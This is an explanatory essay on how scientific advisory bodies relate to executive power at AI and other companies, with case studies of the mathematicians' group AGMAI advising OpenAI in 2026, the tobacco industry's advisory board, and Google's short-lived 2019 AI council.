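# Scientific Advisory Bodies to Powerful Technology Companies and the Separation of Advice from Executive Power

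## What it means to advise a company and to decide for it

A scientific advisory body is a standing group of experts that gives recommendations to an organisation but has no power to carry them out. Governments have relied on such bodies since the Second World War, as have companies whose products depend on difficult science or carry unusual risks. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models and now use advisory bodies too. They ask outsiders whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon and, since autumn 2026, how to publish the mathematical results their models produce.

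Executive authority is the power to commit an organisation's money, staff and products to a course of action, together with responsibility for the result. A chief executive has this authority, while a professor on an advisory panel does not. Most disputes about advisory bodies concern roles between these two. For example, a panel without a vote may still be entitled to a public answer, and a committee with no say in what a company builds may still be able to keep a product off the market. Scientists sometimes join the board that runs the company, and they are then no longer advisers, whatever their reasons for joining.

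### The four steps of a decision

Making a decision involves several jobs that different people can do. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, the economists Fama and Jensen (1983) divided it into four steps: initiation (proposing a use of the organisation's resources), ratification (approving the proposal), implementation (carrying it out) and monitoring (measuring how well the people in charge performed and rewarding them accordingly). They grouped initiation and implementation as "decision management", because the same people usually do both, and ratification and monitoring as "decision control".

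Fama and Jensen studied organisations whose managers bear little of the financial result of their own choices and are therefore tempted to spend other people's money to suit themselves. They argued that the ones that survive give the management and control of decisions to different people, and they found this pattern in large corporations, big law and accounting partnerships, mutual insurers and nonprofits. Auditors apply the same idea on a small scale when they recommend that the clerk who sends out bills should not also record payments. One person may still manage some decisions and control others, so long as nobody has exclusive rights to do both for the same decision.

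Combining all four steps can also work in a small firm, where one or two people often hold all the knowledge that matters and, if they also own the firm, bear the losses from their own mistakes. Large organisations lack both conditions. Knowledge is spread among many employees and is hard to pass on, so it makes sense for the people who have it to propose and carry out decisions, while others higher up approve and monitor them. In Fama and Jensen's account, a board of directors at the top hires, pays and dismisses the senior managers and approves their most important plans.

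Fama and Jensen's argument applies only partly to a company with a dangerous product. They were writing about the protection of investors, who receive whatever is left after a company has paid everyone else. A person whom an AI model might harm has usually not invested in the company and has no vote in it. The argument therefore gives a reason for a check on the chief executive, but no particular reason for scientists to hold it. If anything, Fama and Jensen expected insiders to dominate a board because they know the business, with outsiders adding expertise the managers lack, such as in law or the relevant technology. An outside scientist fits that description in most companies, knowing the field better than the executives do but the company much less well.

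### The release of an AI model, step by step

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's rules for models that might kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It assigns most of the four steps to named people or groups.

OpenAI staff measure what a new model can do and write a Capabilities Report. If the model needs safeguards, they also write a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each and the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group then studies the evidence. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or recommend better safeguards if it finds the existing ones too weak. The group's members are OpenAI's own leaders rather than outsiders, and the company's leadership appoints them for one-year terms and chooses the chair.

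Approval belongs to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, who makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any remaining risk. The leadership can decide without the Safety Advisory Group, which, as OpenAI put it, has no ability to "filibuster". Engineers then handle execution. They open the model to users, perhaps to a small trusted circle before the general public, and keep the safeguards running. Monitoring is split between staff, who look for misuse and failing safeguards, and a committee of the board of directors, which can review decisions and demand reports. The full board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

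The chief executive approves a release and also commands the people who propose and execute it. This is ordinary, since senior managers in any hierarchy approve what junior ones suggest. But it leaves the board as the only body able to control the chief executive's decision, and the 2025 rules do not require the board to review a model before its release.

Outside scientists have a smaller role. OpenAI may hire third parties to test a model or its safeguards, and the Safety Advisory Group may ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence. A biologist who doubts a safeguard would tell the group, the group would tell the chief executive, and the chief executive would decide. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written later to meet Californian and European law, keeps this arrangement. It also makes the use of outside experts optional and refers to the 2025 rules for the details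 of who decides.

The people these rules govern can also change them. The Safety Advisory Group recommends amendments and the leadership decides on them, as it does on releases. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a rewrite was under way after a model named Astra had come close to the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed Astra as the company's first model to reach that threshold, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Under the 2025 rules, such a model needs safeguards while it is still in development. Someone must therefore propose and approve those safeguards well before anyone discusses a launch date, and an adviser who hears of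 the model only at its release has missed those decisions.

### Who can decide under company law

Under company law, a chief executive can decide for the company, but a biologist advising it cannot. Delaware is the usual example because so many large American companies, including OpenAI, have their legal home there. Under section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages a corporation's business or directs the people who manage it, unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation (its founding charter) provides otherwise. The board therefore delegates authority to the chief executive and can withdraw it. The Delaware courts have likewise treated the board as having final responsibility for the company.

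Section 141(c) allows the board to delegate most of its powers to a committee, though not, for example, the power to change the bylaws. Only directors can be members of such a committee. A director must be a human being, so a university or scientific academy cannot take a seat in its own name. Scientists whom a company appoints to a safety committee can exercise the board's powers only if they are directors. Christiano (2026), for example, announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he was becoming a director of OpenAI's nonprofit and would serve on its Safety and Security Committee.

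Directors may still rely on people who are not directors, and section 141(e) encourages this by fully protecting directors who rely in good faith on an outside expert, provided that they reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence and that the company chose the expert with reasonable care. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018), directors in Delaware, unlike those in Australia, need not make an independent inquiry into the expert's report. They must still think about the report, since the court in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* held that a board is entitled to "good faith, not blind reliance".

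This rule gives directors a reason to ask scientists for an expert opinion, since the opinion may protect them later, but it does not oblige them to follow it. It also prevents a board from leaving a hard question to the scientists and then disclaiming the answer, because the directors remain responsible for the decision and the scientists only provide information.

An outside panel that wants its word to bind the company has three main routes:

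- A contract, in which the company promises to abide by the panel's rulings.
- The charter, because section 141(a) permits the certificate of incorporation to give powers of the board to other people.
- A trust, in which trustees hold a special class of stock. Under sections 141(d) and 141(k), a charter can entitle the holders of one class to elect certain directors, and those holders can then vote to remove them.

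A press release or an internal policy does not bind a company, but public authorities can bind one from outside. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained when they let OpenAI restructure. One requires directors to consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' profits, when deciding on safety and security. But a panel of scientists cannot use the state's power to enforce such terms.

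A contract is the simplest of the three routes, but, as Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) point out in *How to design an AI ethics board*, a panel that relies on one cannot force the company to comply. If the company ignores a binding ruling, the worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract, which a rich company may be willing to accept. The contract can also include exceptions, such as letting the directors override the panel if they reach the same voting majority as the panel did.

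### A ladder of authority

The positions between pure advice and full command form a ladder of five rungs.

1. Consulted at will. The company asks when it likes and owes nothing afterwards, as with the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine mathematicians who have advised AI companies since September 2026 and have no decision-making power at any of them.
2. Owed an answer. The company has a duty to respond, usually in public and by a deadline, but may say no: in Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, the company commits itself to answer each recommendation from its outside panel on content moderation within 60 days.
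3. Able to delay or block. The body has stopping power, meaning that it can hold up a decision without choosing what happens instead, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can with the release of a model.
4. Binding on set questions. The body's ruling settles the matter within a fixed field, so that Meta must implement every ruling on a post among the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*.
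5. Able to appoint or remove directors. The body chooses some of the people who run the company, as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does.

The ladder ranks bodies by formal power, which is easier to establish than influence. A chief executive may follow every suggestion from a panel that has no formal rights, and a committee with a veto may never use it. The ladder also leaves out how broadly a decision applies. Meta's Oversight Board belongs on two rungs because it issues both binding rulings on single Facebook posts and recommendations on Meta's policy for all such posts. A ruling has more formal force, but a recommendation may affect far more people if Meta accepts it.

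Of the four steps, a body that the company only consults, or must reply to, contributes to the proposal. The powers to stop an action and to issue binding rulings belong to approval. The right to choose directors is the furthest removed from any particular product and gives the most influence over monitoring, because the people who appoint a board help decide who can dismiss the chief executive. None of these roles includes execution, since a panel that began to direct engineers would become part of the management.

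### Five questions for the designer of a board

A company that sets up such a body has to decide how much authority to give it, among other things. Schuett and colleagues wrote their paper as a toolbox for AI companies that want an "ethics board", which they define as any collective body intended to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour. They pose five questions: what responsibilities the board should have, what its legal structure should be, who should sit on it, how it should make decisions and whether those decisions should be binding, and what resources it needs.

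Schuett and colleagues list six possible responsibilities for a board. It could advise the directors, oversee the release of models and the publication of research, support risk assessments, review the company's risk management, interpret its ethical principles, or receive reports from whistleblowers. A board that advises on strategy helps propose decisions, one that oversees releases may help approve them, and one that reviews risk management monitors the company's practices. Schuett and colleagues also warn that if other teams come to rely on the board's risk assessments, they may do their own less thoroughly, which would be harmful where the board can only make a quick check.

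The main question about a board's legal structure is whether it is inside or outside the company. An external board is a separate legal entity with a contract, and it is less subject to the company's internal incentives. An internal board is made up of employees, who can find information more easily and understand how the company works. But senior management can disband an internal board at will, and its members have less protection if they argue for something unwelcome. Membership covers how members are appointed and removed, how many there are, and their expertise, hours and pay. Resources include money, information and access to outside specialists.

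Schuett and colleagues caution against treating a board's decision-making rules as clerical detail. A board that needs a very large majority, or a quorum it seldom reaches, will tend to do nothing. If only the company can call a meeting, the board cannot respond to an emergency that the company would rather not discuss.

Whether an ethics board's decisions bind the company depends largely on the board's structure. A contract can make an external board's decisions binding, but Schuett and colleagues consider binding force "very difficult, if not impossible" to secure for an internal board. The internal board they describe consists of employees, who answer to the management they would be trying to restrain. Under Delaware's section 141(c), a committee inside the company can wield nearly all the power of the board of directors, but its members are directors, who already hold that power. In 2023,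 Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, and they expected many companies to resist creating another because it would reduce their control.

Boards without legal force can still put pressure on a company that refuses their advice. They can publish the advice, and their members can resign in protest. Employees may threaten to leave, and shareholders may take up the cause. Schuett and colleagues also suggest further research into letting an ethics board appoint one or more of the company's directors. They weigh the options by reasoning and by reference to a few existing boards, so their paper is more useful for identifying a company's options than for judging how well any of them works.

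## How mathematicians advised OpenAI in autumn 2026

In September 2026 AGMAI, which has the lowest level of authority, recommended how OpenAI should publish a large batch of mathematical results. OpenAI published them a week later. Both the advice and the results are public, so an outsider can check the publication against the advice.

### From a declaration to an advisory group

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argued that AI companies damage mathematics when they use its famous open problems as benchmarks for their models' abilities, and they wanted mathematicians and the companies to address this urgently. Martin Hairer (2026) reports in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the declaration by 22 September.

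OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board, and it wanted advice soon. In a post of 21 September, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company reported that a model it had begun training on 28 August had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize, and more than 100 other long-standing problems. The pace had surprised OpenAI's own mathematicians, and its staff were debating how to tell the rest of the field.

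The mathematicians OpenAI approached did not want to be its board. "We didn't want to have any special relationship with OpenAI," Melanie Matchett Wood, a professor at Harvard, said in The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026). Wood thought an independent group could serve mathematicians better and give the same advice to any company. She also complained that the companies' output often included plagiarism, presented ideas unclearly, left much of the scientific process undocumented, and usually had no human willing to take responsibility for it.

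The refusal was amicable. By AGMAI's own account, the mathematicians decided "in agreement with OpenAI" to form an independent group and then invited others to join, so OpenAI had contacted only some of the eventual nine members. According to a summary in InternetUA's *OpenAI залучила незалежну групу математиків для оцінки результатів ШІ* (2026), some mathematicians, including one member of the group, described the process to The Verge as confusing.

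### How AGMAI works

The group introduced itself on 21 September in AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guest post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog. Its members are François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Wood. All nine hold posts at universities or research institutes in Europe or the United States, and Gowers, Hairer and Witten have Fields Medals.

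They accept no payment for the work. The Institute for Advanced Study, an independent research centre in Princeton, hosts them and, according to Hairer, has helped mainly with computing, legal questions and communications. Nobody outside the nine takes part in their discussions. Hairer also wrote that they had signed nothing that limits what they say in public or whom they consult, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements.

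AGMAI will advise any AI company whose work could greatly affect mathematics, and it promises to publish its recommendations on its website. Publication is the only pressure it can apply. A company can disregard a recommendation, but readers of the website can then see that it did. Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *OpenAI рассказала, как будет работать с независимой группой математиков* that OpenAI committed to consulting the group on assessing and publishing results and on scientific standards, and that OpenAI would have no say over the group's position.

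The founding text also leaves each company responsible for its own decisions. This protects the mathematicians from blame for releases they did not control, and it means OpenAI cannot excuse what it published by claiming that nine eminent mathematicians approved it.

AGMAI is modest about whom it represents as well. It calls itself "one possible channel of communication" between mathematicians and the AI industry.

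### Hairer's reasons and doubts

The day after the announcement, Hairer, who has posts at EPFL in Lausanne and at Imperial College London, explained his decision to join. AI companies had been posting important results on their own websites with what he considered abject scholarship and minimal effort at presentation. He did not see how mathematicians could complain about this if they refused to tell the companies how to do better when asked. He saw no sense in refusing on principle to talk to companies that had already changed mathematical research and raised hard questions about credit and priority. He also thought a refusal would give OpenAI an easy publicity win by letting it portray mathematicians as "out of touch luddites". He had signed the medallists' declaration, which called on the companies to act, and thought it would be hypocritical to back away from the first chance to talk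 to one of them.

These reasons all concern the drawbacks of refusing to advise OpenAI, so they hold even if the company doesn't follow the advice. Hairer admitted that the companies "can choose to simply ignore" the group. He also expected them to spin whatever it said, using publicity departments far larger than anything the mathematicians could muster. He conceded that the nine were not a representative sample of a profession with strong and varied opinions, and that any advice would upset a sizeable part of it.

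Jerome Buzzi, replying under Hairer's post, doubted that advising AI companies was useful. He wrote that if the companies had been interested in academic standards, they could easily have hired mathematicians to help them conform. He thought mathematicians should put their energy into organising themselves and understanding the new tools. OpenAI already employed mathematicians, so it almost certainly had people who knew how to cite a paper. But its employees could not supply the opinion of the wider profession, or the credibility that comes from consulting it. Hairer and Buzzi differed over whether mathematicians would get enough in return for lending OpenAI that credibility.

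### The recommendations of 29 September

AGMAI put a feedback form online with its announcement. Eight days later, its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) reported more than 600 replies. The survey had asked only about OpenAI's announcement that it had many results, without giving details, but the group drew from the replies recommendations for any lab whose models might significantly affect mathematics. It said that "a clear plurality of respondents" supported them. A plurality can be well under half, and the respondents had chosen to take part. The replies are evidence that the nine listened to people outside their own circle, but they do not establish that most mathematicians agreed with the recommendations.

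AGMAI began the document by saying that it did not endorse testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that other scientists cannot use, and it asked the labs to stop. The rest of the document is advice for labs that continue anyway.

The advice rests on the norm that mathematicians who publish a paper understand its argument, have checked it themselves and take full responsibility for it. If the paper is important, they then travel to seminars and conferences to explain it and answer questions. A model can now produce a proof that the person who prompted it cannot follow, which leaves nobody able to do these things. AGMAI therefore asked labs to release significant results as soon as possible, to help fund the human effort that should follow to understand them, and to let mathematicians direct that effort.

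If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, the old customs of posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks are enough. For papers that nobody yet understands, AGMAI set out five technical rules.

The lab should tidy up its proofs before release instead of leaving this to mathematicians. It should search the literature for related ideas and cite the papers that introduced them, even if the model found the same ideas independently. It should also prompt a model to rewrite each proof as a conventional paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements. AGMAI accepted that current models might fall short of what mathematicians expect of one another, but thought a lab should still do the best it could with them.

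AGMAI said that papers should go into a scholarly repository that no AI lab controls, with permanent identifiers, a record of later changes and preferably a place for comments. In the same rule, it strongly recommended that labs stop treating mathematical results as marketing for their models.

For every result, the lab should disclose the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated computing cost.

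As far as possible, the lab should also formalise its proofs, which means rewriting them in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check each step. This check shows that the proof is valid for the theorem as written in Lean, but someone still has to confirm that the Lean version matches the theorem mathematicians were asking about. AGMAI therefore asked for a "challenge file", which states the theorem separately so that a program can compare it with the theorem proved. If formalising a paper would delay it unacceptably, the lab could release the paper first and state clearly how much a computer had checked.

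The last rule is that a lab releasing many results at once should also publish a document explaining how it chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty the model tried and failed to solve. Readers cannot judge a model from a list of solved problems without knowing that number.

AGMAI also said that labs should financially support the work of understanding their results, on a scale that reflects the results' importance and complexity. Alonso (2026), in *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*, mentions grants and conferences as examples. AGMAI turned down executive authority over this money, as it had over the companies' products. It did not want to distribute the funds itself or let the labs choose the recipients, so it assigned that task to existing nonprofit institutions with established procedures for doing so.

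The final part of the advice concerns access to powerful models. Alonso describes a fear that the world will be divided into scientific tiers. Capucci (2026), who counts himself part of the mathematical community, liked the document mainly because it began by inviting the labs not to solve the problems at all. He took AGMAI's point to be that the labs would help mathematics more by giving every mathematician equitable access to frontier models than by solving the problems themselves.

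### OpenAI's release of 6 October

A week after the recommendations, OpenAI published hundreds of papers. It wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had been consulting AGMAI and had drawn on the group's advice and public recommendations.

The release contained 372 results that solved open problems or made substantial progress on them, and a single AI agent had produced almost every one from a single prompt, according to a summary of Scientific American's reporting in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the problems were fully solved and that special cases were solved in another 27%. They rated at least three of the results as worthy of a Fields Medal. There were more papers than results because many results came with more than one paper.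 Palazzolo counted 722 papers in *How OpenAI Beat Math*. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises a report by The Verge, gives 719 and notes that OpenAI had removed three papers by 8 October, which probably explains the difference.

The table compares the release with the recommendations one by one.

| What AGMAI recommended | What OpenAI did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Said that it was important to continue | Not followed |
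| Release results as soon as possible | Published 15 days after announcing that it had them | Followed |
| Handle papers that a human understands in the traditional way | Unclear which papers, if any, a mathematician had fully understood | Unknown |
| Cite earlier work and write readable papers | Promised better citations and exposition in future releases | Unknown |
| Use a repository that no AI lab controls | Used its own repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code | Not followed |
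| Record changes and make papers permanently citable | Set rules for revisions and citations and kept a public history | Followed on changes; permanence unknown |
| Do not use results as marketing | Presented the release as a contribution to knowledge | Disputed |
| Disclose model, prompts, reasoning, time and cost for each result | Gave prompts and reasoning summaries for ten results, and an average for computing | Partly followed |
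| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Supplied Lean proofs for about 42% and promised more | Partly followed |
| Report failures and how the problems were chosen | Published the number of problems attempted | Followed on failures; choice of problems unknown |
| Fund human understanding | Promised workshops, conferences and special programmes | Partly followed |
| Let existing nonprofits distribute the money | Named no distributor in its announcement | Unknown |
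| Give mathematicians equitable access to powerful models | Had not yet released the model, but said it was working on it | Not followed by 6 October |

Some of these entries make OpenAI look better than the details justify. Only ten of the 372 results came with prompts, which is less than 3%. AGMAI had asked for the time and cost of each result, but OpenAI reported that the average one took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service, so readers can't tell from this whether a famous problem took ten minutes or a week. Leech and colleagues also objected to calling the ten accounts of how the model had worked "reasoning traces", because they are compressed summaries.

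The figures on failure are more informative. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 open problems to the model, so it obtained results on roughly 9% of them, compared with 45% in an earlier announcement. Without the total, a reader might have supposed that the model could settle most of the problems mathematicians gave it. AGMAI had asked for this kind of figure, and OpenAI chose to publish it although it made the model look less capable than before.

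Whether OpenAI formalised enough of its results depends on how much was possible. According to Signal Desk, it had formalised 300 main results out of 719 manuscripts. The Lean proofs correctly prove the statements written in them, but Leech and colleagues pointed out that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that those statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three papers over a sign error and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues thought repairs on this scale were normal for frontier mathematics, but the repairs show why AGMAI wanted a public record of changes, which OpenAI kept.

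OpenAI conceded that its repository did not yet meet the group's guidelines and wrote that it was still looking for "community-hosted alternatives" that would. A company seldom has much to lose by moving its papers to someone else's server, so OpenAI may only have needed more time.

The request to stop testing is different because it would have halted a line of research. OpenAI did not mention the request in its post, but in effect answered it by saying that it wanted to give scientists its best models and considered continued tests on mathematics and other sciences necessary to develop the tools for doing so. Omitting the request was a mild case of the spin Hairer had predicted, since a reader who knew AGMAI's advice only from the post would not have learned that the group opposed the testing that produced the results.

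### The objection from the Association for Human Mathematics

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), a group that wants human understanding to remain central to mathematics, condemned the release the next day. AHM (2026) wrote that mathematicians had not asked for this work, and that OpenAI claimed to derive its legitimacy from AGMAI while ignoring the "central premise" of AGMAI's position, which was its request to stop. It called the publication of more than 700 files at once "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power". It denied that the release advanced mathematics and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Tao reposted the statement on his blog on 7 October.

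AHM was right that OpenAI had not followed AGMAI's first request. It is less certain that this request was the central premise, since AGMAI wrote the rest of its document for labs that would go on testing. OpenAI already had more than 100 solutions eight days before AGMAI made its request, and AGMAI wanted existing results released quickly. Publishing those solutions was therefore consistent with the advice, but continuing to test was not. AHM's complaint about the volume of the 700 files did not come from AGMAI, which had foreseen that a lab might release many results at once and asked only for an extra document to accompany them.

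The two groups also disagreed about what mathematicians should do next. AGMAI existed to talk to companies, while AHM wanted mathematicians to walk away from OpenAI. If enough had done so, OpenAI would have lost the credibility that made an advisory group worth having, so AHM's threat might have given AGMAI more leverage. It is unclear whether OpenAI or AGMAI replied to the statement.

### From mid-October to December

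Other mathematicians did not take up the call to break off relations. On 22 and 23 October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard, where one of their five working groups discussed collaboration between academia and AI labs. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends "sustained partnerships, guided by the mathematics community" that put people first, particularly trainees. It also recommends that subject experts guide the building of shared libraries of formal proofs. The participants agreed with AGMAI that mathematicians should set the direction, but they were friendlier to the companies than AGMAI was in its opening paragraph.

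András Juhász, a professor at Oxford, went further the day after the summit. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he argued that mathematicians should protect people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but should not keep problems unsolved just to preserve a familiar way of working. He wanted public knowledge to grow, whether humans, AI or both made the discoveries. He admitted that he feared for his own job, and thought many recent statements had confused such fears with the purpose of research. His argument counts against AGMAI's request to stop testing, but much less against its publication rules, which also serve public knowledge.

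The tests continued to produce results. By 27 November, AI had helped to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how prime numbers are distributed, and a harder form of the Navier–Stokes problem. Brune and van Erven (2026) list both among the year's achievements in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, a draft plan for the Netherlands. They also hold that humans must remain responsible for understanding a result and vouching for its correctness, which is the norm AGMAI had started from.

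AGMAI had addressed its advice to every lab, but there is no public sign that Anthropic used it, and it is not known whether Google DeepMind did. Anthropic's mathematicians kept working on famous problems. On 21 November, ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reported that one of them claimed to have solved such a problem with help from Claude, the company's model.

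Even a release from Anthropic that followed every recommendation would have proved little, because the company had met several of them before AGMAI existed. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), published on 10 August, reported that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the proven share of the zeta function's zeros that obey the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Two mathematicians at Anthropic studied and validated the proof and wrote a concise note on it for experts, Claude produced a version in Lean, and two outside specialists examined the paper. Humans understood the mathematics of at least this result when the company released it.

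### How much the advice changed

The August example also makes it harder to claim that the advice changed what OpenAI did. A leading AI company might already publish Lean proofs with an important result, so OpenAI might well have supplied them without being asked. Before AGMAI gave any advice, OpenAI was also discussing how to inform mathematicians, and it might have released its results in October anyway. Nobody outside the company knows what the release would have looked like without the nine mathematicians.

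OpenAI's statement that it drew on the advice is some evidence that the advice had an effect, but the company gained from making it. The sentence about the repository is better evidence, because OpenAI admitted there that its release fell short of AGMAI's guidelines, and a company that wanted only the group's good name had no need to mention this. OpenAI promised to fund workshops and conferences a week after AGMAI asked for such support, and the count of attempted problems matches a specific request. Either could have had another origin, but together they make it likely that the advice had some effect on how OpenAI published.

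There is firmer evidence that the advice did not affect what OpenAI researched. AGMAI asked for the testing to stop, and OpenAI announced that it would continue. Refusal is easier to observe than influence, because a company that complies may have already intended to do the same thing. A single round of advice can therefore show that eminent advisers and published advice are not always enough to stop a company, but it does not show how often such advice works.

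OpenAI was also an unusually favourable case for outside advice. It had asked for help, thousands of mathematicians had just protested, and most of the recommendations concerned paperwork that would cost a rich company little. Advice against launching a profitable product would be harder for a company to accept. Within mathematics, OpenAI has yet to fulfil its promises to move the papers to a repository it does not control and to let someone else decide who receives its money. Whether it does so will show more about its willingness to follow advice than anything it did in the first week.

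## Who appoints, pays and dismisses the advisers

AGMAI's members refused payment, and OpenAI did not choose all of them, so they could criticise the company without risking an income. Few advisers to companies have that much freedom, because the executives they advise usually choose them, set their pay and decide how long they stay. Each of these decisions can influence the advice.

A company that can appoint a respected scientist who already shares its view has no need to bribe anyone, so influence through appointments is the hardest kind for outsiders to see. A few bodies avoid this by filling their own vacancies, as the trustees who choose some of Anthropic's directors do. Pay matters most when its value depends on the advice, for example when an adviser owns shares in a company whose product may be unsafe. Advisers also have a reason to please anyone who can renew their short terms or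 dismiss them at any time. They can resign, however, as nine members of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, did in 2022.

The fifth part of independence is control over the agenda. Even honest, unpaid advisers with secure seats cannot warn a company about something it never asks them to consider. A company that sets the agenda may therefore have little need to control its advisers in other ways, as the American cigarette industry found.

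### The tobacco industry's advisory board

In December 1953, after researchers showed that cigarette tar caused skin tumours in mice, the heads of the leading American cigarette companies met in New York and hired a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton. The next month they placed "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement, in 448 newspapers. It denied that anyone had proved that smoking caused disease and promised that the industry would pay for independent research. A new Tobacco Industry Research Committee would distribute the money, advised by a board of scientists "disinterested in the cigarette industry".

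This Scientific Advisory Board had reputable members, including researchers from Harvard, Johns Hopkins, Cornell and the University of Chicago. The committee's scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, was a geneticist who had been president of the University of Michigan and had run the organisation that later became the American Cancer Society. Little had long thought that heredity largely explained who developed cancer, so the companies did not have to tell him to doubt the case against cigarettes.

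The board's main job was to judge applications for research grants, and it promised the winners "complete scientific freedom". *Council for Tobacco Research*, a page on SourceWatch, an activist wiki hostile to the industry, calls this promise partly true but misleading, because a funder that selects friendly scientists has no reason to interfere afterwards. That explanation does not fit all the grant-holders. *What Scientists Funded by the Tobacco Industry Believe About the Hazards of Cigarette Smoking* (Cummings, Sciandra and colleagues, 1991) surveyed scientists who had grants from the industry's research council in 1989. Most of those who replied believed smoking was addictive and caused serious, often fatal diseases, but only about one in six said their own research concerned the health effects of smoking.

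The companies therefore benefited more from the board's remit than from the scientists' opinions. The board spent its time on the basic biology of cancer, heart disease and lung disease. It was not responsible for giving a collective verdict on cigarettes, and it had no authority over what the industry told the public about them. Good scientists could do good work for decades under this arrangement while the companies cited their research as a sign that it was still unclear whether cigarettes caused these diseases.

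In the 1960s the committee, by then renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, also began to fund "special projects" that its advisory board did not review. In its proposed findings before the trial, the US Department of Justice (2003) put these projects under the same heading as "witness development". It alleged that lawyers recommended which research to approve and that the companies accepted their recommendations. Studies that point to other causes of lung cancer are useful to a defence lawyer, as are scientists who will describe them to a jury. Because the special projects ran under the Council's name, they also benefited from the advisory board's reputation.

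Judge Gladys Kessler decided the case, *United States v. Philip Morris*, in August 2006. She ruled that the major cigarette manufacturers had broken federal racketeering law by deceiving the public about smoking for half a century. The promise of independent research was central to the deception she described. She found that the Council had served the companies' public relations and their defence in court, and that lawyers had controlled the special projects. An appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009. The Council had already closed after the companies' 1998 settlement with the American states.

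The tobacco case is better evidence of how an advisory board can mislead the public than of how often boards do, because few companies with such boards are running a fraud. The tobacco companies kept their eminent advisers and let them choose grants freely because the important decisions were made elsewhere. Any company could do the same on a smaller scale, without dishonest intent, by giving its scientists the interesting questions while sending the dangerous ones to its lawyers.

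### Google's council of 2019

Google also had full control over its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, but a staff revolt ended the council. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) introduced eight members on 26 March 2019 who would help the company with hard questions under its AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness. They included an economist who studied privacy, a mathematician, a philosopher and a former US deputy secretary of state. Google planned to hold four meetings during 2019 and publish a summary of the discussions.

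One member, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, recounts in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (2019) that she asked people at Google how they had chosen the members. They told her they wanted people who knew things the company did not, who differed widely from one another, and who would criticize forcefully but also listen and change their minds. Google planned to spend a whole day, at least a quarter of the time it expected from members, on a "stress test" of its draft policy on face recognition.

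Two of the choices caused trouble at once. Dyan Gibbens ran a company that developed autonomous systems for the defence industry. MIT Technology Review's *Google's AI council faces blowback over a conservative member* pointed out that this was contentious at Google, where thousands of employees had protested against supplying AI to the US Air Force. Kay Coles James, president of the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, drew far more anger. On 1 April a group of employees published an open letter that called for her removal and described her as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" (Fortune, 2019). Common Dreams' *Worker Power Wins* (2019) reported that nearly 2,500 Google employees and more than 300 outsiders signed it. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism* records that Alessandro Acquisti, the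 privacy economist, resigned from the council.

On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google closed the council, which had never met. Google added a note to Walker's post saying that the council could not function as intended "in the current environment" and that the company would find other ways to get outside opinions.

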